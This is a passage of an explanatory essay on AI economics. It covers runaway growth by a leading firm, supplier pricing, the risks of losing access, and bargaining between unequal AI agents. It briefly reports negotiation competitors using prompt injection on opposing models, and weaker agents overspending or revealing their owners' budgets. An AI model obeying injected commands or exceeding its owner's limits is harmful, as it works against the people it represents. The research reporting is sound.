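In an appendix, Davidson asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating AI research before its rivals and then buying up most of the world's compute. It would then need to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, before a competitor caught up.

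The world has about $400 trillion of such capital, far more than any company could buy. Davidson assumes that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital that can build more of itself and has nine months left to expand it. If this capital doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion. But Davidson estimates that it would double once a year just after AGI. At that rate, it would reach only $1.7 trillion in nine months and take more than eight years to pass $400 trillion.

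Davidson considers this outcome unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". A company is easier to coordinate than a country, so it could more easily refuse sales that help others catch up. But its government would have to stand by while it acquired enough industrial power to threaten the state.

Kokotajlo, who had earlier argued that near-equal rivals may fail to restrain a frontrunner, replied that Davidson overestimates copying. If AI makes the leader's economy advance a hundred times faster than normal, he argued, foreign engineers will still need months to take apart a new product and work out how to make it, and by then it will be obsolete. Spying will also become harder once AI does the research, because few humans will know anything worth stealing. He concluded that even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked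 it or imposed a very strong embargo. He thought a company might be able to as well.

Davidson asked why copying would not speed up as much as inventing, since a copier has more clues to work from. He and Kokotajlo had imagined different followers. Kokotajlo was thinking of humans without comparable AI, while Davidson assumed that other countries would have their own powerful AI or rent it from the leader.

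Kokotajlo then considered a follower six months behind. Its AI might already be superhuman and copy faster than people can, but at the height of an intelligence explosion the leader's research could be about a hundred times faster still. Davidson agreed that such a gap might make copying too slow. But he expected software to run out of room for improvement, and the follower's AI would soon after be about as good as the leader's. If robots and factories still had years of build-up ahead, the follower could take part in it.

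Kokotajlo expected the two phases to overlap, which might let the leader control more than half of the useful physical capital before the follower's AI caught up. He and Davidson also disagreed about companies with rare skills. Davidson thought that if the leader offered ASML poor terms, the company could wait six months and deal with the follower instead. Kokotajlo thought the leader could buy ASML, poach its staff and suppliers, or outwit it.

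Davidson came to think it more plausible than before that one company could take over the world economy, though he would still bet against it. Much of the disagreement depends on how quickly factories and robots could double, which nobody can measure yet. Chinese models now trail American ones by six or seven months, about as long as the lag in their example, but growth is far slower than in that example, so the lag does not give the United States a comparable economic advantage.

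### Do economists expect growth like this?

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2 per cent to American output over ten years, with people who think the world economy could grow by more than 30 per cent a year. For comparison, an economy that doubles every two years, as in Davidson's example, grows by about 41 per cent a year.

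*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper by the Council of Economic Advisers, lists nine estimates of AI's economic effect. Acemoglu's range is 0.9 to 1.6 per cent over ten years, and Goldman Sachs's figure is 7 per cent. The highest ten-year estimate, by Aldasoro and colleagues, is 20 to 45 per cent. Even 45 per cent over ten years adds only about 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, so a 14-year lead would produce a gap much closer to twofold than to Davidson's 128-fold.

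However, all but one of these estimates assume that AI replaces only part of human labour. The exception is a 2001 model by Hanson, in which machines can do every human task and growth reaches 45 per cent a year. The Council leaves AGI out of its analysis for this reason. So when economists and AI researchers quote such different growth rates, they often disagree about what AI will be able to do as well as how an economy would respond.

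Forecasts for the next few years also vary widely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out modest, substantial and extreme scenarios to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

Even complete automation might not produce Davidson's curve. Robots need land, energy and raw materials, and a shortage of any of these could hold growth down however many robots a country builds. The growth rate might also rise to a high level and then stay there. If two countries both grew at a steady 18 per cent a year, one with a 14-year lead would have an economy about ten times as large as the other's, which is an enormous advantage, but the ratio would stay constant.

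### What a late start costs

Countries that adopt AI late could fall far behind even if nobody tries to exclude them. According to Coefficient Giving, income per head in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's before the Industrial Revolution and is about a twenty-fifth today, even though the new technology eventually spread around the world.

Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, gives the mathematics behind Coefficient Giving's model of countries that automate ten years late. In the model, firms hand a task to a machine as soon as the machine does it more cheaply than a person. Machines become cheaper everywhere at the same rate, but poor countries reach this point later because wages are low, loans are expensive, and reliable electricity and engineers are scarce. The delay in years is

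*D* = *h* × log2(*c*)

where *h* is the time in which the cost of machines halves and *c* is the poor country's disadvantage in the cost of machines relative to labour. If machines are ten times less competitive with workers there and their cost halves every three years, the delay is about ten years.

Historical evidence roughly supports a figure of this size. Latham-Proença uses Diego Comin and Marti Mestieri's study of 25 technologies in 139 countries. The internet and personal computers reached slow adopters about six years after fast ones, and mobile phones about eight years after. After adoption, non-Western countries used new technologies on average only about 47 per cent as intensively as Western ones, so Latham-Proença adds a few years for slower uptake.

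To isolate the cost of the delay, the model compares a poor country with itself. In one version it receives the boost to growth immediately, and in the other it receives the same boost *D* years later. If automation eventually adds *B* to the yearly growth rate, the first version ends up richer by a factor of

*e*^(*B* × *D*)

Before automation, the rich countries in the model grow by 2 per cent a year. If their growth rises to 18 per cent, *B* is 0.16, which with a ten-year delay gives the central scenario's fivefold gap. The formula gives these factors for other delays and growth rates:

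| Delay | Growth reaches 7.7% | 12.1% | 18% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| 10 years | 1.8 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 16.4 |
| 20 years | 3.1 | 7.5 | 24.5 | 270 |

The same ten-year delay produces a much larger income gap when the leading economies grow faster. The first two growth rates correspond to automating half and three-quarters of the work that humans do now, so the gap would be much smaller if automation were only partial. Faster falls in the cost of machines can also narrow it. If that cost halved every year instead of every three years, the delay in the earlier example would fall from ten years to 3.3, and the income gap at 18 per cent growth would be a factor of 1.7 instead of 5.

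Late adopters still become much richer. In the central scenario, income per head in low- and middle-income countries outside China starts at $4,200. By the model's equations, it reaches roughly $22,000 after 25 years with the delay and $108,000 without it. Latham-Proença estimates the total shortfall over those years at $1.25 quadrillion in present value, about 12 times the world's current yearly output.

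These amounts depend heavily on the 18 per cent growth rate, which Latham-Proença takes from a theoretical scenario by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which the economy invests 56 per cent of its output. The model also leaves out trade and capital flows between countries, either of which could narrow or widen the gap. This gap eventually stops widening, unlike the one in Davidson's equation.

### A second Great Divergence?

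Industrialising countries pulled ahead of the rest of the world in what historians call the Great Divergence, and the Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI will cause a second one. It compares countries' investment, AI performance and use of AI, and finds that the United States generally comes first, China second and the European Union third, but it does not model how large the gap might become.

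The gap is widest in private investment. American companies invested $109 billion in AI in 2024 and Chinese companies invested $9 billion, though this overstates the difference in total spending, because China's public sector spent an estimated $56 billion in 2025. The gap in model quality is much smaller. A Microsoft report quoted by the Council found that seven countries had leading models, and that Israel, the last of the seven, was only 11 months behind the United States.

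Use of AI is spread more widely still. Middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, but low-income countries accounted for less than 1 per cent, partly because they lack electricity. This supports Latham-Proença's premise that being able to use a model over the internet does not make a country's economy ready for it.

The Council also notes that AI investment added to American output at an annualised rate of 1.3 per cent in the first half of 2025, and says this seems to rule out the lowest growth estimates. But those estimates concern AI's eventual effect on productivity. Building a data centre adds to output during construction, even if the AI it houses later proves of little use.

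The paper is partly a case for the Trump administration's policies, which seek American dominance through faster construction, deregulation and technology exports. It also praises Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains whose members include Japan and Qatar. By Davidson's reasoning, exports to these partners would make the United States richer but also help them keep up with it.

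## Who captures the gains when suppliers of unequal AI compete?

When a company rents out advanced AI, the price determines how buyer and seller divide the surplus, which is the value the trade creates beyond its cost. Suppose C has a task that costs $10 in computing time on either A's system or B's. The result is worth $1,000 to C if A's superhuman system does the task, and $80 if B's human-level system does it.

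If A is the only supplier, it can charge just under $1,000, and C gains almost nothing. If B offers its system too, it can charge as little as $10, which would leave C $70 better off. A has to match that gain, so it can charge at most $930. If a second supplier has a system as good as A's, the two undercut each other until the price is close to $10, which economists call Bertrand competition.

| Suppliers | Price C pays | A's profit | C's gain |
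|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | $1,000 | $990 | $0 |
| A and B | $930 | $920 | $70 |
| A and an equal rival | about $10 | about $0 | about $990 |

A weaker rival therefore guarantees the buyer a minimum gain but does not eliminate the leader's profit. With the rival, B, in the market, the leader, A, still takes 93 per cent of the surplus. The buyer, C, buys nothing from B but would gain nothing without B's offer.

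In general, A's highest price is

value of A's system − (value of B's system − B's cost)

so the floor depends only on B. If A's system improves until its result is worth $2,000, the price rises by $1,000 and C still keeps $70. If B's system improves until its result is worth $500, C keeps $490. C benefits from A's progress only once B has matched it. With a lag of six or seven months, B might do today's $1,000 task equally well by next summer, and the price would then fall to about $10. To go on earning $920 a task, A has to keep finding work that B's system can't yet do well.

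A would also need to know what each task is worth to each customer. Suppose a second customer values A's result at $300 and B's at $80, and would therefore pay A at most $230. If A must set one price, it earns $920 by charging $930 and losing the second customer to B, but only $440 by charging $230 and keeping both. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes a model with a similar result, in which low-value users switch to a cheap open-weight model, high-value users stay, and the leader does best by cutting prices for those in between. Anthropic and OpenAI can offer the middle group lower prices because each sells a family of models at different prices.

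### Scarce compute, switching costs and collusion

So far, A has been able to run as many tasks as its customers want. Suppose instead that A and an equal rival can each run only 100 tasks a day, while customers have 300. Neither supplier needs to undercut the other, because customers will bid the price up to $930. If B has no spare capacity either, the $70 floor disappears.

The profit may then go to whoever controls the scarce input. If A and its rival bid against each other for chips, the chip maker can raise its price until it collects most of the $920. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips. Nvidia's quarterly revenue has since grown from $44 billion to $82 billion in one year, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). But *Artificial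 Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, warns against inferring market power from concentration alone, because a company can also win a large share by being more efficient.

Switching costs raise the price further. If C already uses A's system and moving to B would cost $30 a task, B's offer leaves C a gain of only $40, and A can charge $960. Even if B's system were as good as A's, A could charge about $40 instead of $10. Taboga lists several sources of switching costs, including stored conversations, coding agents that a firm has set up with the right permissions, and links to other software. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) adds the know-how a firm gains from working with one model, some of which is useless with another. A customer that expects these costs can ask for a discount before it signs, but few can predict how dependent they will become.

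*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) predicts that as models get cheaper, profits will move to the interfaces and stored memory that make it hard for customers to switch suppliers. Korinek and Vipra suggest common technical standards so that a business could replace one model with another without rewriting its software.

Two equal suppliers might also collude to keep the price at $930, perhaps without the explicit agreement that competition law forbids. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) studies sellers that let language models set their prices. These agents keep notes on earlier decisions and reason about how competitors will respond. The same abilities might help them settle on high prices without communicating, though this is not a finding of the study. Shared investors could also soften competition. Amazon, for example, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic,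 and a price war between them would hurt both investments.

C is safer from collusion if B's model is open-weight. A and B could agree on a price, but they can't get every hosting company that might run a copy of B's model to join the agreement. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* makes the related point that open-weight models hold prices down mainly because customers could switch to them, whether or not many do.

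### When the leader keeps its best system

A might refuse to sell its best system and instead use it in its own business to compete with C. If A could do the task as well as C, it would make $990 instead of $920, gaining the $70 that C would have kept. But if A lacked C's experience and customers, and its result was worth only $600, A would make $590 and do better to sell.

If A withdrew from the market, it would hurt C more than it would help A. B would become the best supplier and could charge $80, leaving C with nothing. If B's model were open-weight, competing hosts would keep the price near $10 and C would keep its $70. In either case, C might lose its own customers to A's business.

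A supplier can favour some customers without shutting out the rest. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4. Korinek and Vipra note that this put the three companies' competitors at a disadvantage. They suggest that if AI becomes as essential as electricity, regulators could treat its suppliers like utilities and require them to serve similar customers on the same terms.

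A could also hold a better system in reserve until a rival gets close. Days after Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which scored higher. Some commentators suspect that American laboratories keep finished models ready for such moments, but Taboga finds no public evidence of this. Anthropic might already have planned its release for that week.

### How many suppliers can survive?

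C does best with two equal suppliers, but this may not last, because at a price of $10 neither supplier earns anything towards the cost of training its model. Korinek and Vipra saw something close to this in late 2024, when many observers thought the leading laboratories' prices barely covered their running costs. Their models were very similar. In user comparisons, the top-ranked model had only about a 58 per cent chance of beating the fourth-ranked one.

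Korinek and Vipra compare these laboratories to the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many companies entered those markets and lost money for years, each hoping to be among the survivors. When the losses became unsustainable, most left, and the few that remained could charge monopoly prices. Frontier AI might consolidate in the same way. Spending on training compute has roughly tripled each year, so a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers. But the market is also growing, and Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether it would grow faster than training spending.

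Unlike a social network, ChatGPT becomes little more useful to each user as more people join. Newcomers with enough money could therefore still break in, as Elon Musk's xAI did when it reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. But better AI also speeds up AI research, which gives the leader an advantage that leading platforms did not have.

The market has become less concentrated since 2023. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. The index is 10,000 for a monopoly, 5,000 for two equal suppliers and 2,000 for five. The leading supplier also changes often. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models,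 at some point in 2025.

Customers like C give B no income, so to survive, B needs either simpler work, where A's advantage is small, or support from a government or investors. If B left the market, A could charge $1,000 again. All of A's customers would therefore gain from keeping B in business, but each would prefer that the others paid for it.

### What buyers paid and chose

Prices have fallen much as the example predicts. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that the price of the cheapest class of models halved every 1.1 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years, while flagship prices showed almost no trend. Demirer and colleagues found that models matching the best of 2023 had become about a thousand times cheaper. But the average price paid per token (the fragment of text by which suppliers bill) stayed roughly constant because buyers moved to better models. Many flagships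 now reason at length before they answer, which takes more computing, so their high prices are not all profit.

It is harder to explain why buyers paid so much for closed models when similar open-weight ones were available. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models with the same test scores, but supplied less than 30 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter in 2025. If the models were equal, sellers of closed models should have lost their customers or cut their prices.

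Part of the answer is that customers buy a service, and the model is only one component. Taboga points out that published weights come without agent software, hardware or a company that a hospital can sue. Hosting companies fill some of these gaps, but unevenly. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared companies that host the same open-weight models and found large differences in quality. One host's copy answered knowledge questions almost normally but failed badly at multi-step reasoning. Customers can't tell from the price how good a copy they are getting, so B's $80 system may be worth less than $80 in practice.

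Buyers also differ in what they need. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers use models close to the frontier, while people use much weaker ones for translation and role-play. *State of AI* (2026), which analysed 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, concludes that closed models get the high-value work, while open-weight models get the cheap, high-volume work.

In 2026, the balance on OpenRouter changed quickly. Taboga estimates how much of its weekly traffic went to the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

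| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the four laboratories (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 at $2.19 per million output tokens, when OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Even so, the four laboratories' share on OpenRouter hardly changed for a year. It fell sharply only when several Chinese companies had good, cheap models. In the week to 22 November 2026, Chinese models processed 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

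The American access restrictions of June 2026 probably sped up this shift but did not start it, since Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* dates the lasting Chinese lead on OpenRouter to 19 March. Price was a strong motive. The startup Lindy reportedly saved several million dollars by moving all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

These figures overstate what the American laboratories have lost. Their own traffic on OpenRouter grew almost fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026, and they earn far more per token. In mid-2025, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open-weight ones $0.23. At those prices, closed models with 23 per cent of the tokens would still bring in about 70 per cent of the revenue. OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market, since it exists to make switching easy. Many companies buy directly from OpenAI,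 Anthropic or Google, and they may switch less readily. Demirer and colleagues found that about half of firms used only one model in a given month, and that most of the others gave more than 90 per cent of their work to one.

The arrival of Kimi K3, a near-equal rival, did not drive the price down to cost. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, compared with $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $50 for Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 also uses more tokens than most models, so running a standard set of tests on it cost $2,437, only 29 per cent less than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Within days, Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and paused new subscriptions, which left it no reason to cut its price to attract more customers.

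### Factories, materials and skilled labour

C's $1,000 depends on a factory, materials, skilled workers and customers who trust it, as well as on A's system. Companies that invent general-purpose technologies have often captured only a small part of the value. If that holds for AI, countries without frontier models could keep much of the gain, since they have most of the world's factories and workers.

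Owning something scarce also improves C's bargaining position. The price of $930 assumes that A names a price and C can only accept or refuse. If A instead can't use its system for this task without C's factory, and the two agree to split evenly the $920 that A's system adds over B's, C pays $470 and keeps $530. C's position weakens if a thousand similar factories want AI and A has the compute to serve only a hundred, because A can then sell to whichever factories pay the most.

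Even so, C may not keep its share for long. If all its competitors rent the same AI, they will undercut each other, and much of the saving will go to their customers. A country can still gain, because its consumers pay less. It can also tax production on its soil, including in factories that foreign AI companies own.

Stock prices offer some evidence that complementary assets protect companies. When Kimi K3 appeared, the shares of Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that mainly sell models, fell by 35 and 17 per cent in two days. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop AI but have large businesses in shopping, games and cloud computing, lost about 1 per cent each, and Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, gained 4 per cent. Taboga attributes the difference to what these companies own besides their models. He warns that other news also moved the markets on those days, including renewed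 fighting between the United States and Iran. The difference may also arise because a conglomerate's share price depends less on any single product.

The losses of Zhipu and MiniMax also fit the pricing example. Before July, Zhipu had the best open-weight model. When a second strong follower arrives, the price of B's system falls towards cost, which hurts B more than it hurts A.

The argument from complementary inputs weakens as AI improves. A system that works in C's factory for a year may learn much of what C's engineers know, and A could then sell that knowledge to C's competitors. Robots that can build factories would let A replace C's factory too, but not its minerals or land. A country with lithium may therefore keep its bargaining power longer than one with skilled machinists. Most middle powers, such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, are strong in expertise and manufacturing, so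 they are more exposed to this loss of bargaining power.

### Strategies for middle powers

Most middle powers cannot build frontier models. They could more cheaply aim to rent the best systems on the same terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. American AI companies have reason to support this, because foreign customers increase demand and help pay for training.

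The American government may need more persuading. Middle powers supply much of what its AI industry depends on, including Dutch chip-making machines, Taiwanese chips and South Korean memory, and Washington also wants their diplomatic and military support against China. They could make this help conditional on access to frontier AI. The threat to withhold it is credible only if they have an alternative, most obviously working with China. A close American ally would then be risking its defence to protect its supply of AI, so Washington might not believe the threat.

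In *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy*, the political scientist Zenobia Chan recommends that smaller countries hedge. Her goal is "resilient access", which means that essential AI stays affordable, works in local languages and can be replaced if the supplier or the politics change. For this, a ministry that buys from both American and Chinese companies must also be able to move its data and applications from one to the other, which it can confirm only by trying. Chan worries that the market may split into frontier AI for those who can pay and "good enough" AI for everyone else. In the pricing example, that split would leave the poorer customers with B's $80 system.

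Middle powers also need a plan in case they fall far behind anyway. They could demand a slowdown in AI development, or demand that the leader build a superintelligence that refuses to help conquer them. Under a related proposal, the system would guarantee them equal access to frontier AI. The United States might agree, since it would give up little that it wants and gain their cooperation.

The promise is hard to make binding because the leader could retrain the system, switch it off or build another without the restriction. To rule this out, the leader would have to give an AI lasting military and political power, which its own citizens might well reject. Outsiders would also have to verify that no combination of people and other AIs could overpower the restricted system. A middle power has the most influence while its factories and chips still matter, so it would have to ask for such guarantees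 before it knew whether it needed them.

### When a supplier withdraws access

Renting AI is a weak basis for prosperity if the supplier can cut off access at any time. The American order of June 2026 barred only non-Americans from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but American customers lost access overnight too. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Anthropic took both models offline for everyone because screening users was too complex.

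The risk of withdrawal lowers what A can charge. At $930, C is equally well off with A or B, so any extra risk makes B the better choice. If C expects interruptions to cost it an average of $40 a task, A has to cut its price to $890. In 2026, some buyers responded to this risk by using more than one supplier. Oren Michels, head of the software company Barndoor AI, told Dawn that a large company might once have bought only from Anthropic or only from OpenAI, but that now "no one buys only one". The American government did not bear the cost of this risk itself, which may have made it readier to impose the restrictions.

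The danger to C grows once it depends on A. Suppose C has rebuilt its factory around A's system and dismissed the staff who used to do the work. If access ends, C can't simply return to B and its $70 gain. Production may stop for months, costing C far more than it has saved. A government that controls A could threaten to end access to extract concessions unrelated to AI, such as military bases or votes at the United Nations.

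An open-weight model on C's own machines is the best insurance, but it can only be as good as the models that followers choose to publish, and C's own government must allow it. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that China will want models as capable as Mythos to be open. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best work, C would keep the models it had already downloaded, but this fallback would stop improving while A's systems continued to improve.

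## What happens when a stronger AI deals directly with a weaker one?

An open-weight model that stopped improving a year ago can still translate a manual as well as it did then. But in a contest such as a lawsuit, its value also depends on which system the other side's lawyers rent. B's human-level system is therefore worth more to a customer that mostly uses it for ordinary work such as translation than to one that often faces opponents equipped with A's superhuman system.

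Suppose C and another firm are fighting over $1,000. With equal systems, each can expect to get $500. If only one of them uses A's system, it can expect $800. C's expected share is then:

| C uses | Opponent uses B's system | Opponent uses A's system |
|---|---|---|
| B's system | $500 | $200 |
| A's system | $800 | $500 |

C can expect $500 using B's system, but only $200 if the opponent switches to A's, even though B's system is as good as before. Whichever system the opponent uses, C would pay up to $300 more for A's system than for B's, and the opponent would do the same. If both pay that much, A collects an extra $600 and the dispute ends as it would have if both had used B's system. C and its opponent would do better to agree to use only B's system, but each could gain by secretly switching to A's.

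Contests and ordinary work are not always easy to tell apart. Writing an advertisement seems like ordinary work, but the advertisement may sell less once competitors use a better AI system to write theirs.

Bargaining is only partly a contest. If a seller would accept $40 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay $70, any price in between leaves both better off, and they compete only over how to divide the $30. Because either side can walk away, a weak agent that respects its owner's limit can lose no more than its owner's share of the $30. A defendant in a lawsuit cannot walk away, so the defendant's losses are not limited in this way.

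### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents traded real goods for the company's staff. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in San Francisco about what they wanted to sell and buy, and Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for each person's agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

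Anthropic ran four parallel markets with the same people and goods, but only one determined which goods were actually exchanged. In two markets, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an equal chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model. Anthropic could compare how the same person or item fared with each model.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
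|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. The evidence is strong for the number of deals, moderate for prices and weak for satisfaction.

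Together, the price estimates imply that an item cost about $5 more when Opus sold it to Haiku than when Haiku sold it to Opus, compared with a median price of $12. The same buyer bought a broken folding bicycle for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The difference in the number of deals was also large relative to the average of about 5.4 per person in the market that counted. Opus users may have taken some of their extra deals from Haiku users, so giving everyone Opus would not necessarily have produced two more deals each.

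The price estimates may overstate how much better Opus bargains. Anthropic assigned the models at random but could not assign the transactions, so Opus agents may have just found better opportunities. The participants were also volunteers trading with colleagues. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it charges more for Opus.

People with the weaker agent, Haiku, generally didn't notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for deals by Opus, on a scale that ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other, with 4 meaning fair to both. An average near 4 could also come from deals that were unfair in opposite directions. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku. If people had no preference, a split at least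 that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

With only 28 people, the comparison could easily have missed a real preference, so it doesn't show that people can't notice such a disadvantage. But these participants had an unusually good chance to notice it, because they saw their results from all four markets before ranking them, while an ordinary customer would see only one deal.

### Weak buyers and weak sellers

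*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested larger differences between models, though only in simulations. Nine models, from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o3, negotiated the prices of real vehicles, houses and electronic devices. Both agents knew the item's actual retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its own budget, and the seller's agent knew an estimate of the wholesale cost.

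Zhu and colleagues measured what a weak agent costs its owner, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones. They compared 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Discount from retail price | Average payment compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 6% | |
| Weak | Strong | 3–5% | 1–2% higher |
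| Strong | Weak | 11–17% | 7–14% lower |

A weak agent cost sellers more than it cost buyers. The paper treats a 14 per cent lower payment as a 14 per cent drop in the seller's earnings, which probably understates the loss because the seller still has to pay for the goods. If an item costs the seller $80 and normally sells for $100, a price of $86 cuts the profit from $20 to $6.

The buyers' losses look small partly because the retail price usually acted as a ceiling. Even a strong buyer got only 6 per cent off when dealing with a strong seller, so a weak buyer that got 3 per cent off lost half the available discount. The average payment was about $1.4 million, which suggests that the percentages mostly reflect houses, and 2 per cent of that payment is about $28,000.

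Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that a small shop with a cheap agent may be in more danger than its customers, although they worry about consumers with small models on their phones dealing with merchants who use large ones. Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when the buyer used GPT-3.5, while changing the buyer's model moved it by at most 2.6 points when the seller used GPT-3.5.

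Some weak agents also ignored their owners' spending limits, so the owners could not rely on them to walk away from a deal they couldn't afford. GPT-3.5 exceeded the buyer's budget in about 6 per cent of cases and the smallest Qwen model tested in about 12 per cent, compared with less than 2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Agents overspent only when the budget was below the retail price, so the people with the least money were the most exposed. Some agents with generous budgets revealed them when the seller asked, and then paid more than the retail price.

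Tough negotiators don't always make the most profit. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit margin as a seller but lost many sales. GPT-4.1 balanced price against the risk of losing the sale and earned 13.3 times as much in total as GPT-3.5.

### The same model in different hands

Bargaining would still be unequal if everyone had the same model but some people were better at instructing it. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), the economists Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would haggle over a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could find a similar car for $22,000, so the two agents had $4,000 to divide. Everyone had the same goal, could test their instructions first, and earned more if their agents did well.

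The results varied at least as much as when people haggled with each other directly. Participants' personal characteristics, including gender and personality, explained about 17 per cent of the variation, even though the agents had no information about them. The text of the instructions, converted into numbers, explained 63 per cent. Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an AI agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency" and suggest it could become a new source of inequality. Imas's slides report that better models made "not much of a difference".

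This seems to conflict with Project Deal, where the model mattered and instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices. But Anthropic wrote the agents' instructions from interviews of less than ten minutes, which probably evened out differences in skill. Imas's participants wrote whole strategies, and their negotiation was simple enough that a better model may not have helped much. Neither experiment shows whether the model or the instructions would matter more in a negotiation such as a merger.

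A large competition between AI negotiators supports the view that instructions matter. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports that dominant agents were especially good at claiming value, while agents that were friendly or asked questions tended to reach more deals. Some competitors also used prompt injection, inserting commands into a message in the hope that the opposing model would obey them. An agent that obeys such commands can lose badly even if it negotiates well.

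### Does the stronger model get the larger share?

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, provide the most detailed evidence that capability alone does not determine the outcome of a negotiation. They ran 9,840 simulated negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer that knew whether demand for a product was high or low negotiated with a manufacturer that did not. The two had to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and in most of the negotiations each round of delay reduced the value of the deal.

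More capable models produced more joint profit. Leaving aside the cost of delay, the companies' strongest models achieved 98.9 per cent of the greatest possible joint profit, and the weakest achieved 91.0 per cent. The weakest models also reached agreements that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the strongest never did. Two older models that do not reason before answering caused nearly all of these agreements.

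The agents' shares of the surplus depended heavily on which company made the model. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share was 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 per cent for Google's and 70 per cent for Alibaba's. When the companies' strongest models negotiated with each other, Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 67 per cent as a buyer and 48 per cent as a seller. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was almost as good at creating surplus but kept only 27 per cent as a seller. Liang and Xu conclude that the company behind a model predicts its share of the surplus better than its capability does.

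This conclusion applies less to unequal agents than it appears to, because a model has no capability advantage over its own copy and the pairings across companies were all between top models. The main direct test of inequality paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.2 kept 52 per cent as the buyer and 65 per cent as the seller, partly by holding out longer. The stronger model won the larger share in both roles, as in Project Deal, although this is only one pair of models. The two findings are compatible if bargaining style decides the split between near-equals and capability matters more as the gap grows.

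Patience had a larger effect than either. In the GPT pairings, the buyer's share ranged from about 26 per cent when the buyer lost more from delay to about 67 per cent when the seller did. A company can tell its agent to act as if it had little to lose from delay, which might make up for a weaker model. But the agents in these negotiations knew each other's patience for certain, while a real opponent might not believe that the agent was willing to wait. If both companies did this, the advantage would cancel out and the negotiation would probably take longer.

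### Agentic inequality

In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) consider how such differences could affect a whole society. They define agentic inequality as disparities in power, opportunity and outcomes that arise when people and organisations have unequal access to AI agents, or have agents of unequal ability. They distinguish three dimensions of this inequality.

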